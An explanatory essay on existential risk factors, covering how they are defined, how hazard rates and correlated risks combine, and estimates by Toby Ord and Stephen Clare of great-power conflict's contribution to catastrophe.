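# Existential risk factors: how risks compound and when early action matters

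## What is an existential risk factor?

An existential risk factor is a condition or event that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, an event or process that destroys humanity's long-term potential. War between great powers is the usual example. Even if a third world war came nowhere near killing everyone, the hostility around it would speed up work on new weapons and leave governments less able to cooperate against a pandemic. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the term its current meaning in *The Precipice* (2020). Looser versions of the idea are older. Security writers, for example, had by then been calling climate change a "threat multiplier" for more than a decade.

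Researchers had tended to study dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence one at a time. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord complained about this habit, comparing it to dividing the total risk into silos. He said that people who cared about humanity's survival would admire someone who worked on asteroids, but would see someone who worked on tensions between China and America as doing a different job. Yet asteroid risk is far below 1% over a century, and Ord thinks great-power conflict contributes more than that.

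### Global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Ord sorts existential catastrophes into three types by what becomes permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation continues, but in a form with little or no value. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord gave the example of a totalitarian regime that gains global power and enslaves people with no prospect of escape.

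*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why existential catastrophe can't be defined simply as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the definition would have to specify premature extinction. Some outcomes that leave people alive also seem about as bad. A nuclear war might reduce a small surviving population to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning, or extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves therefore considers definitions based on lost value, lost expected value and lost potential, and suggests that the last two are equivalent once "potential" is properly spelled out. Each definition needs a threshold for how large the loss must be. Greaves allows that either 50% or 90% of the future's expected value would be reasonable.

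*Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, argues that defining existential risk by loss of value ties its study to one group's values. It recommends studying the risks separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. The objection applies most strongly to dystopia, because people disagree about which societies have little value. It applies less to extinction, which anyone can recognise without first deciding how bad it would be.

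A global catastrophe is very severe worldwide harm from which recovery remains possible. Many writers, including ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), use the term more broadly and count extinction as its extreme case. The literature has no single threshold for a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* reports one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and, by Ord's estimate, roughly a tenth of everyone alive. That is far above the first threshold and near the second, yet Europe recovered. Whether a catastrophe is existential depends more on whether the harm is permanent than on how many people die. A bloodless coup that installed a permanent world dictatorship, for example, would meet neither threshold on the day but would still be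 an existential catastrophe.

### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

Existential risk is the possibility of an existential catastrophe or, when quantified, its probability over a stated period. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Cumulative risk is the probability of catastrophe over a whole period, determined by the hazard rate throughout that period.

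Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year. The chance of getting through one year is 0.999, through two years 0.999 × 0.999, and through a century 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.905. The cumulative risk over the century is the remainder, about 9.5%. Simply adding up a hundred annual risks would give 10%, which is slightly too much, because the hazard of the ninetieth year threatens only a world that has survived the first eighty-nine. When the hazard rate changes from year to year, the same method works with a different survival chance for each year:

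cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

Here h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year and h_T the rate in the last.

A risk factor raises these hazard rates. If a period of great-power hostility doubled the annual rate from 0.1% to 0.2% for twenty years and then ended, the cumulative risk over the century would rise from about 9.5% to about 11.3%. The hostility could add this risk without being the direct cause of a catastrophe.

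Ord uses the same arithmetic to put an upper limit on natural extinction risk. If that risk had been 1% per century, Homo sapiens would have had about a two-in-a-billion chance of surviving its roughly 2,000 centuries, so the true figure must have been much lower. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a published version of the argument by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, which puts the risk below one in 870,000 per year, but also cites Seth Baum's caution that this estimate ignores how natural threats might interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation. Those fragilities are risk factors. Volcanoes may erupt as often as they always did, but the danger from an eruption changes when people depend on long supply chains and a few exporting regions for their food.

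### Risk factors and security factors

*Existential risk factor*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, summarizes Ord's definitions. An existential risk factor increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor decreases it. Ord explains risk factors with a thought experiment in which a button removes one condition from the coming century, such as any chance of war between great powers. If total existential risk would fall, the condition is a risk factor, and the size of the fall measures how much it matters. Ord guesses that removing great-power war would cut the total by about a tenth. He tentatively suggests better education as a security factor.

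Medicine has drawn the same distinction, between diseases and risk factors, for decades. Smoking raises the chance of lung cancer, heart disease and stroke, and a health ministry that organised its work entirely by disease could fail to notice how many of its cases had a common source. High blood pressure also raises the chance of heart disease and stroke. When a smoker with high blood pressure dies of a stroke, removing either factor might have prevented the death, so the shares of deaths credited to different factors can add up to more than 100%. Ord notes that his buttons overlap in a similar way, so pressing one may reduce the effect of pressing the next.

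The definition also fits other outcomes. The forum entry cites Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg for an analogous concept in work on human extinction, and Tobias Baumann for one in work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A risk factor for one outcome may not be a risk factor for another. For example, a very powerful world government might lower the chance of extinction through war but raise the chance of permanent tyranny. It would be a risk factor for existential catastrophe as a whole if the increase in risk were larger, and a security factor if the decrease were larger.

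Almost anything can qualify as an existential risk factor, which worried Ord. He gave Fitch the example of mass unemployment as a possible factor: if artificial intelligence displaced most human labour, distressed countries might turn to radical policies or new ideologies, and have less capacity to deal with other dangers. One could tell a similar story about inequality or bad schools. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the field is too insular without the concept, but that with it people may drift into generic good works that already have wide support and have little effect on existential risk. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that this could happen because people are good at persuading themselves that the work they already wanted to do reduces existential risk. Showing that something is a factor is therefore not enough to justify working on it. The factor might be small,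 or it might be large but affected by so many other things that one more person's effort would hardly change it.

### Threat multipliers

Security writers reached a similar idea by a different route. In April 2007 CNA, an American research organisation, published the findings of a Military Advisory Board of retired admirals and generals on climate change and national security. The board called climate change a "threat multiplier for instability" in some of the world's most volatile regions. It expected food production to decline, disease to spread, clean water to become scarcer and large populations to move in search of resources, in places where governments already had a thin margin for survival. It expected internal conflict, extremism and authoritarian rule to follow. The board also said that climate change would create many chronic conditions around the world at the same time, whereas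 a conventional threat involves a single entity acting at a particular time.

Sherri Goodman, who led the board, told BuzzFeed News (*Meet The Woman Whose Two-Word Catchphrase Made the Military Care About Climate*) that she put the phrase "threat multiplier" forward one day and it stuck. It echoed "force multiplier", a favourite Pentagon term for things like laser-guided bombs. Goodman and Baudu (2023), in *Climate Change as a “Threat Multiplier”*, trace the spread of Goodman's phrase through American legislation, foreign governments and academic work, and acknowledge that it is still debated. The board's second study used stronger language, calling climate change a "catalyst for instability and conflict", according to the policy institute IISD (2014).

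"Threat multiplier" and "risk factor" are close enough to use as synonyms, with two cautions. The military writers had in mind instability and its consequences for the United States, which are far less severe than existential catastrophe. The word "multiplier" also implies that a factor multiplies other risks, which nobody had established. A factor that doubles every other risk has a large effect where those risks are large and a negligible one where they are tiny, while a factor that adds a fixed amount has the same effect whatever their size. Ord's definition requires only that the factor increase the probability of existential catastrophe.

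### Can probability separate a risk from a factor?

The definition does not say what makes great-power war a factor and an engineered pandemic a risk. A forum post, *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, makes the case that there may be little meaningful difference ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Its first argument is elementary probability. Let X be a catastrophe and Y a supposed factor for it. These three lines are equivalent:

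P(X | Y) > P(X)

P(X and Y) > P(X) × P(Y)

P(Y | X) > P(Y)

Dividing the middle line by P(Y) gives the first line, and dividing it by P(X) gives the third. So whenever Y raises the probability of X, X also raises the probability of Y. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance of great-power war this century, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% with a war and 5% without. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 6%. Someone who learned only that a catastrophe had happened should raise their probability of a war from 20% to one in three. If raising the probability were the only test, catastrophe would therefore count as a "factor" for war.

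The post adds that one can break the total probability of a factor down over the various risks, just as one can for a risk. (The formula it gives for this leaves out a weight: each term P(Y | X₁), P(Y | X₂) and so on needs multiplying by the probability of its own X. The argument survives the correction.)

The post's second argument is about causal order. Climate change and pandemics could each cause a catastrophe directly, and could also leave humanity exposed to something else. Reserving the word "risk" for whatever does the final damage can reverse the usual labels. People usually think of pandemics as risks and wars as factors, but if a pandemic decimated humanity and a war then caused permanent collapse, the war would be the risk and the pandemic the factor. The post suggests allowing a risk to have both direct and indirect pathways to catastrophe.

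Another forum member replied that the first puzzle is mainly about causation in general, not existential risk. Newton's second law equates force with mass times acceleration, and although the equation doesn't show which side causes the other, we know that pushing a sofa makes it move. The reply finds the direction of causation using an approach from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, which is to change one thing from outside and see whether the other changes. Pearl writes P(X | do(Y)) for the probability of X when someone intervenes to make Y true, and P(X | Y) for the probability of X when we learn that Y is true.

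With the invented figures, preventing war lowers the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 5%, provided that war itself does the damage and no common cause lies behind both. The effect is not symmetric, because preventing the catastrophe by something that acts only at the end, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, would leave the chance of war at 20%. The proviso about common causes matters because a sign of danger may not be a cause of it. A rush to buy fallout shelters would be good evidence of approaching danger, but banning their sale would make nobody safer.

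Greaves faces the same problem in defining existential catastrophe, and gives the reply more rigorous support. In a case called "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and, unknown to its subjects, has technology that makes its rule permanent. Years later the subjects find this out. Evaluating the discovery by conditioning, as in P(X | Y), means considering only the possible worlds in which people make the discovery. In nearly all of those worlds the dictatorship is permanent, so the expected value of the future drops drastically, and the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

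Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which means considering what would happen in each possible world if people there found the evidence. Finding it does not change whether a world has a permanent dictatorship. In a world without one, the evidence is just misleading. The discovery therefore makes the future no worse, as common sense would expect. Greaves does not claim to prove this, and grants that someone could reasonably accept the other verdict. The same distinction between evidence and cause applies to risk factors, where confusing the two would do more harm, because money spent on suppressing a symptom does not reduce risk.

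Intervention does not rescue the distinction between risks and factors, though. It separates causes from symptoms, and risks and factors are both causes. In the story of the pandemic and the war, suppose that humanity would have recovered from either one alone. Preventing the pandemic would have averted the collapse, and so would preventing the war. Coming last gives the war no special claim to be the cause. (Such a collapse is a compound risk, one that arises from two or more distinct events together.)

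The test can also be too broad. Greaves imagines that helping somebody across the road changes, through an untraceable chain of effects, which people are later born, and that this leads to a totalitarian takeover a century later. The takeover would not have happened without the help, so the test wrongly counts the help as a risk factor. One can avoid this by counting only effects that are reasonably predictable, or that would persist if circumstances were slightly different.

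The forum reply attributes the remaining difference to the analyst's framing. Someone who works on biological policy is likely to treat great-power conflict as an external factor, while someone trying to prevent nuclear war between India and Pakistan is likely to treat bioterrorism as one. According to the reply, biological dangers are called risks largely because the community was already worried about them in their own right. This seems right about the labels, but the underlying facts don't depend on framing, since two analysts who label war differently could still agree on how far the probability of catastrophe would fall without it. A rough test of whether something is a "direct" risk is whether it could destroy humanity's potential if nothing else went badly wrong. A large enough asteroid plausibly could, and mass unemployment almost certainly could not. Many of the important cases fall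 in between.

### Climate change, war, pandemics and stagnation

Climate change is both an existential risk and a risk factor. Ord looked at models of up to about 20 degrees of warming and found that substantial habitable areas would probably remain, so he knows of no mechanism by which warming would plausibly wipe out humanity. He still assigns a small direct risk, mostly to account for mechanisms nobody has thought of. He points out that nuclear weapons existed from 1945, but scientists identified nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, only in the early 1980s. Ord told Fitch that climate change's indirect role outweighs its direct one. In a century without climate change, governments would have one less thing to quarrel over and more capacity for other problems. The size of both roles is disputed. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Luke Kemp and colleagues, who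 argue that the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored".

Whether great-power war is only a risk factor or also an existential risk in itself depends partly on an unsettled scientific question. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* calls such conflict a risk factor. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* treats it as a risk as well, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war at between 0.05% and 2% over the next century. The direct danger depends heavily on how severe a nuclear winter would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh compares one team's estimate of over five billion deaths after a war between Russia and the United States with another team's prediction of far less soot and milder effects. He concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly damage humanity's ability to respond to other threats.

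War also shows why the description of an intervention needs to specify how it removes the risk factor. Great powers might stop fighting because they had come to trust one another, or because one had conquered the rest. Both would remove the factor, but only the first seems like an improvement.

A natural pandemic is mainly an existential risk factor. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it very unlikely to be the primary cause of human extinction, since the disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. It could more plausibly contribute alongside other causes. Infectious disease played a part in 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. There is a stronger case for calling an engineered pandemic a risk in its own right, because somebody may have designed the pathogen to kill as many people as possible. Even then, ÓhÉigeartaigh suspects that the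 most likely routes to extinction combine one or more pathogens with something else.

Economic stagnation is the hardest of the four to classify, because it depends on how long the stagnation lasts. Founders Pledge includes "a complete halt in growth and progress" among existential outcomes, alongside extinction and permanent collapse. By that definition, permanent stagnation is itself an existential catastrophe. Fifty years of stagnation followed by recovery would be at most a factor, and it is not obvious whether it would raise or lower existential risk. Poorer societies can afford less protection, but they may also develop dangerous technologies more slowly.

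Robert Wiblin, who hosts the podcast, put a version of the permanent case to Ord. If extreme warming left room for only a billion people, there might never be enough researchers and factories to reach the next stage of development. Ord was doubtful, because the world had already achieved a good deal by the time its population reached a billion, and a future population of that size would have today's knowledge and a very long time to add to it. He accepted that the argument must work at some scale, since ten people could not build a spacecraft. Koehler then suggested that a smaller world might still be less likely to ever settle beyond the Earth. Ord answered that if this halved humanity's potential, it would be half as bad as an outright existential catastrophe. Half is the lower of the two thresholds that Greaves thinks reasonable, so such a world would be at the edge of the definition.

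## How much of the total risk can one factor account for?

The fall in total existential risk when Ord's imaginary button removes a factor is that factor's contribution. In Pearl's notation, for a factor F:

contribution of F = P(catastrophe) − P(catastrophe | do(no F))

A factor's share of the total risk is its contribution divided by the total. In the invented example used earlier, preventing war lowered the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 5%, so war contributed one percentage point, or a sixth of the total. Multiplying the chance of war (20%) by the extra risk it brings (10% minus 5%) also gives one percentage point. This shortcut works when the factor is either present or absent, with the same proviso about common causes. It is useful because it separates two numbers that we have different amounts of evidence for. We can use history for some guidance on how often great powers fight,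 but for much less on how far a modern war would raise the chance of catastrophe.

A risk can be measured the same way as a factor, by how far total risk would fall if that source of catastrophe disappeared. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he likes the measure partly because it puts asteroids and great-power war on the same scale.

The scale counts every existential catastrophe as equally bad. *Total existential risk*, an EA Forum entry, argues that this simplification is reasonable in most cases, because permanent collapse might be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but either would be vastly worse than a future in which humanity fulfilled its potential. The entry gives two exceptions. The first is a catastrophe that created suffering on an astronomical scale, which would be much worse than extinction. The second is that some risks are more likely in worlds where humanity's potential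 is high. Advanced AI could increase existential risk but also bring humanity closer to fulfilling its potential, and a measure of risk alone leaves out that benefit.

### How separate risks combine

Total existential risk is the chance of at least one existential catastrophe, so it is usually less than the sum of the separate risks. Suppose one risk has a 10% chance of happening this century and another has a 20% chance. If they are independent, the chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the total risk is 28%. If they are mutually exclusive, meaning that at most one of them can happen, the total is 30%. If the smaller one only ever comes with the larger, the total is 20%. The general rule is:

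P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Simple addition counts the futures with both catastrophes twice, and the last term corrects for this. (The overlap also means that removing one risk is worth more once the other has gone.)

The total risk therefore can't be smaller than the largest single risk or larger than the sum of all the risks. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses, show how wide this range can be. He gives 1 in 10 to unaligned AI, roughly meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values. He gives 1 in 30 each to engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers of human origin, and 1 in 50 to a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and dystopia. He gives 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and less than that to natural risks.

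These figures add up to about 19%. If the risks were independent, the total would be about 18%, and if the other catastrophes occurred only in futures where AI also caused one, it would be 10%. Ord's total is one in six, or roughly 17%. He rounded heavily, so the small gap is weak evidence of how he thinks the risks are correlated. Still, with the individual figures fixed, correlation can change the total by at most a factor of two.

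### A factor shared by two risks

Suppose there is a 30% chance that some factor, such as intense hostility between great powers, is present this century. Risks A and B each have a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if the factor is present and a 2% chance if it is absent. A and B are independent given the factor's state.

| | Factor present (30%) | Factor absent (70%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
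| Risk A | 20% | 2% | 7.4% |
| Risk B | 20% | 2% | 7.4% |
| Both | 4% | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| At least one | 36% | 3.96% | 13.6% |

The overall column is an average of the other two, weighted by 30% and 70%. Total risk is about 13.6%. Removing the factor would cut this by 9.6 points, to the 3.96% in the middle column. Removing risk A completely but keeping the factor would cut it by only 6.2 points, to B's 7.4%. In this example, the factor contributes more to total risk than either of the risks it acts on, although it never destroys anything by itself.

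The factor also makes A and B correlated, because both are likely in the same futures. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by about 0.7 points, since two independent risks of 7.4% each would give a total of 1 − 0.926², or 14.3%. The catastrophes bunch together in the hostile futures, and a second one does little extra harm when the first has already destroyed humanity's potential. The factor is dangerous because it raises each risk from 2% to 7.4%. Compounding raises the total only where it raises the individual probabilities, and evidence that two risks tend to occur together doesn't by itself show that it does.

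The conclusion changes if humanity could recover from A or B alone but not from both together. The relevant row is then "both". If the two 7.4% risks were independent, both disasters would happen about 0.55% of the time. Here both happen 1.2% of the time, so the correlation more than doubles the existential risk.

Ord doubts that double catastrophes of this kind add much to the total risk. He pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that two independent one-in-100 events have only a one-in-10,000 chance of both happening. He then supposed that extreme climate change has a one-in-20 chance and would multiply another risk by ten. If the other risk is a natural pandemic, which Ord puts at one in 10,000 over the century, this adds less than 0.005 percentage points to the total.

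Koehler inferred that a factor's effect depends heavily on the size of the risk it acts on. Ord agreed, and suggested that even moderate climate change might strain governments enough to raise the largest risks, such as AI or engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. On his own estimates for those two risks, that would add about 1.2 percentage points, more than 200 times as much as in the pandemic case. His guess for climate change's contribution as a factor was lower, between 0.1% and 1%.

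The comparison depends almost entirely on that tenth, for which Ord offered no evidence. He said he was just sketching out combinations of numbers, and accepted that strong correlations between disasters could make double catastrophes more important. He also said that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of indirect effects.

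### Why shares can exceed 100%

In the example with the shared factor, that factor accounts for 71% of total risk, and A and B account for 45% each. These shares add up to more than 160% because the same catastrophe can count toward more than one cause's share, just as one death can be attributed to both smoking and high blood pressure.

The effect is strongest when all the causes are necessary. Suppose the only danger were a collapse that needed both a war and a pandemic, as in the earlier story. Each would then account for 100% of the risk, so their shares would add up to 200%. If the collapse also needed a failed harvest, the total would be 300%.

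Shares can also add up to less than 100%. The shares of A and B alone come to 91%, even though every catastrophe in the example involves at least one of them. This is because in futures where both strike, removing A doesn't prevent the catastrophe, since B would still cause it. If two risks always struck together and each was enough to destroy humanity's potential, each would have a share of zero, even though removing both would eliminate all the danger.

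A factor's share of the total risk is how much the total would fall if that factor disappeared and nothing else changed. Ord guesses that great-power war accounts for a tenth of total existential risk, but the shares of all other factors need not add up to nine-tenths. Finding the effect of removing war, climate change and mass unemployment together would require recalculating the total with all three absent, rather than adding up their separate shares.

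### Clare's model of great-power conflict

In 2022 Stephen Clare, who had earlier written the Founders Pledge report on great-power conflict, modeled how such conflict could lead to an existential catastrophe by 2100. He considered the United States, China, India and Russia. Clare said he was not an expert. He had no academic background in international relations, and had prepared by reading several book-length literature reviews and talking to about 20 people with that background.

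Clare sorted the pathways into three groups. Tension between the powers might affect other risks without any fighting. A war might cause a catastrophe directly, with nuclear weapons or something not yet invented. Or humanity might survive the war but be worse off afterwards, because the victor permanently imposed its values or the survivors could not withstand another disaster. He split each pathway except tension into steps and gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of the whole pathway.

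For future weapons, he estimated the steps separately for a century with a great-power war and a century without one:

| Step | With a war | Without a war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents transformative new weapons | over 50% | over 50% |
| Someone deploys them | 30–70% | 5–30% |
| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.5–25% | 0.1–15% |

Some round numbers from inside these ranges illustrate how the chain works, though they are not Clare's central estimates. In this example, the steps with a war are 60%, 50% and 10%, which multiply to 3%. Without a war, they are 60%, 15% and 5%, which multiply to 0.45%. Clare put the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%. The risk from new weapons is then 0.35 × 3% plus 0.65 × 0.45%, or about 1.3%.

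Clare's own total across all the pathways he modelled was between 1% and 2%, and more than 99% of it came through future weapons. Most of the other pathways had at least one step that he considered very unlikely. He gave a 1% chance that a war would lead to a global totalitarian takeover and a 1% chance that such a takeover could never be undone, so he put the chance of permanent rule by the victor at one in 10,000 if a war occurs. He gave similar odds that a war would leave humanity too weak to withstand the next disaster, partly because he expected enough people to survive and rebuild. For nuclear winter, he started from Luisa Rodriguez's published estimate of an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between America and Russia would trigger a severe one, and lowered it to about 5% because the underlying science is disputed.

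Clare warned that some of his probabilities might change by a factor of ten with more research, but thought that most of them could change that much without affecting his main conclusions. This seems right if only one number changes. If both steps of the totalitarian pathway were ten times as likely, however, the pathway would be a hundred times as likely and would add about 0.35 percentage points to the total. Clare's nuclear figure is also lower than Ord's. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war would alone be 5% to 10% of Clare's total, which is hard to reconcile with more than 99% of that total coming from future weapons.

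Clare's total also differs from war's contribution as Ord would measure it. With the round numbers above, preventing war for the century would cut the risk from 1.3% to 0.45%, so war contributes about 0.9 percentage points. The remaining 0.45% is the risk that the new weapons would carry even without a war.

The largest omission is international tension. Clare left it out because he was too uncertain about its effect for a model to be useful. He thought tension would probably make it harder for countries to cooperate and would speed up work on dangerous weapons. But it might also speed up work on defences, and a divided world might be less likely to make the same policy mistake everywhere at once. Still, leaving an effect out of a sum is the same as setting it to zero, and zero is an odd best guess given the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly,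 yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, according to 80,000 Hours.

Clare observed that his 1% to 2% agreed well with Ord's guess of a tenth of one in six, or about 1.7%. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Clare knew Ord's number when he published his own and the two men were counting rather different things. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a century without any chance of great-power war would be safer because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Much of that benefit would come from lower tension, which Clare left out.

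Several of the academics Clare consulted disliked the model because it was probably missing feedback loops. A new weapon may raise or lower the tension that led to its invention, but the model was a chain of steps in which the chance of war was a fixed input that later steps couldn't change. The model also revealed little about the many ways in which a tense world differs from a calm one. Other critics objected that it left out some actors. Rogue states may develop weapons of mass destruction themselves, and a regional quarrel can draw in the great powers, as happened in the Balkans before the First World War. Clare agreed that the model didn't capture all the dynamics. He had left these actors out mainly for practical reasons, though he also believed that most of the risk came from the great powers' direct dealings with one another.

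A reader of Clare's work also questioned the last step of the weapons chain. Clare thought states would be unlikely to use a weapon that harmed everyone, including themselves, except by accident or in desperation. The reader argued that a state that wants to deter attack has a reason to build such a weapon and convince its enemies that it would be used. The easiest way to convince them may be to set up a system that really would use it.

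### How far to trust the estimates

The numbers from Ord and Clare are careful guesses. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 such claims covering 13 kinds of hazard. They found that no single method is best and that researchers often cite figures from poor applications of a method when more robust estimates exist.

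One example is the doomsday argument, which tries to infer how long humanity will last from our position in human history, on the grounds that we are unlikely to be living very near its beginning. The argument can't do much to settle the question because its versions give such different estimates. One puts the chance that humanity won't survive another 5,100 years at less than 2.5%, while another puts the chance that it won't survive the next century at 20%.

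Beard and colleagues also describe the method Clare used, which breaks an unprecedented event into a chain of steps and multiplies their probabilities. They present it as a way of using history, assuming that the separate steps have precedents even if the whole chain does not. Great-power wars have broken out many times, but there is no precedent for the effects of a weapon that nobody has invented, and nearly all of Clare's total comes from scenarios that include that step.

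Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods for collecting expert opinion, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. These methods would show whether several informed people, working separately, reach similar estimates, though they can't supply the missing data either.

*A critique of The Precipice* praises Ord's mathematics of combined risks but is much more sceptical about the numbers that go into it. It takes them to be plausibility judgments based on intuition, general knowledge and conversations with experts. Nobody can learn from experience whether such judgments are any good, because an existential catastrophe happens at most once. The critique adds that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. Its four writers disagreed about whether unreliable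 numbers are better than none.

Ord asked readers to treat his figures as showing the right order of magnitude, and said that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even this surprisingly precise for such a subject. A commenter suggested that the factor of 3 may just restate the claim about order of magnitude. Many of Ord's figures are powers of ten, and on a logarithmic scale anything between about 3% and 32% is closer to 10% than to 1% or 100%. The post also notes that the largest estimates could be too high by a much larger factor than they could be too low, since a risk estimated at one in ten could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher.

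Some of these errors affect a factor's contribution more than its share of the total. If Ord had overestimated every risk by a factor of three, war's contribution would fall from 1.7 points to about 0.6, but its share would still be about a tenth. An error in one large risk can change the shares too. If the true risk from AI were 1 in 1,000, Ord's total would drop to about 9%, and any factor that worked mainly by making AI more dangerous would lose most of its importance.

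Picking the largest of dozens of rough estimates also tends to select ones that are too high, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. A June 2026 forum post used a model of this effect to examine whether the top existential risk estimates are 50,000 times too high. Estimates for risk factors seem at least as vulnerable, because there is little data on the many candidate factors.

A factor's share of the total risk also needs a stated baseline. In estimating the total risk at one in six, Ord assumes that humanity will recognise the danger and make a serious effort to reduce it. If people carried on as usual, he thinks, the risk would be about twice as high, and a tenth of it would be 3.3 percentage points instead of 1.7.

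In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reassessed four of the main risks. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, that the risk from nuclear war had risen, and that the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers. His original figures were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and he didn't think any of them had changed by that much.

Ord gave two reasons for thinking that climate risk had fallen. Humanity had put itself on a lower path of emissions than the worst scenarios assumed. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees, which makes extreme warming less likely. Ord noted that this second change didn't make the planet safer, but showed that it had already been safer than people feared. Only the change in emissions counts as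 weakening a risk factor.

Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last major nuclear arms treaty between America and Russia was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn from the field. In the book, Ord had called a great-power war this decade "almost unthinkable". He did not say in the talk whether he would still attribute a tenth of the total risk to war.

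### Newer estimates of the chance of war

Clare has revised his estimate of the chance of war more than once. *Can a war cause human extinction*, a forum post from January 2024, lists three figures from his later work: a 45% chance of direct great-power conflict this century, a 10% chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War, and a 1% chance of an extinction-level war. The post questions the 1% figure because the estimated value of preventing war depends directly on it.

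Clare reached that 1% by assuming that wars will keep breaking out about once every two years and that their death tolls follow a power law, a distribution in which enormous wars are rare but never so unlikely that they can be ignored. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so a war that killed everyone would need to be over 30 times as severe. The historical record doesn't show that the power law still holds for wars that large.

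In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare put the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and called anything between 10% and 50% reasonable for the coming decades. He started from a base rate of about two great-power wars per century over 500 years, which suggests a 2% chance each year and an 80% chance of at least one in the next 80 years.

That model also implies only a 20% chance that the great powers would have stayed at peace for the 80 years since 1945. This is some evidence that war has become less likely, and Clare discusses possible reasons, including nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy and the growth of trade. But one-in-five events are common, and there were several close calls during the Cold War. He concludes that the peace has not yet lasted long enough to show whether war has become less likely.

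Public expectations are gloomier. Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III* quotes a 2025 survey by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in which 40% of respondents expected a world war within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who expected war, not the probability they assigned to it. They might all have put the probability close to 50%, with 40% of them thinking war slightly more likely than not.

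The newer estimate of the chance of war affects the final answer less than the uncertainty about new weapons does. A 35% chance of war by 2100 works out at about 0.55% a year, and a one-in-three chance within 30 years at about 1.35% a year. If the higher rate continued until 2100, the chance of war by then would be about 65%, and war's contribution in the worked example based on Clare's model would rise from 0.9 percentage points to about 1.7. Clare's range for the chance that new weapons would cause an existential catastrophe if used in a war runs from 0.5% to 25%, a factor of fifty.

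## How does one risk make another more likely or more damaging?

One danger can make another disaster more likely to begin, more damaging, or both. A drought might drive two countries to war, for example, and a war might destroy hospitals needed in a later pandemic. The existential risk from a disaster is the chance that it begins multiplied by the chance that it then becomes existential, so doubling either number doubles the risk.

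### Four causal routes

Two disasters may share a cause. Droughts and heat waves often occur together, according to *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks* by ALLFED, a research organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. The same spell of high pressure that keeps rain away also lets the sun heat the ground. On a larger scale, ALLFED expects that rapid progress in AI could heighten nuclear tensions and make bioweapons easier to engineer and cyberattacks on infrastructure more powerful. When disasters share only a cause, preventing one doesn't make the others less likely.

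In a cascade, one failure causes the next. In March 2011 an earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami, which flooded the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Without power, the operators couldn't cool the reactors, and three reactors melted down. A higher sea wall or generators on higher ground could have prevented the meltdowns. A very large solar storm, like the Carrington Event of 1859, might start a longer cascade. It would do little direct harm to people on the ground, but it could cut off electricity over a wide area, and with it water pumps, refrigeration and communications.

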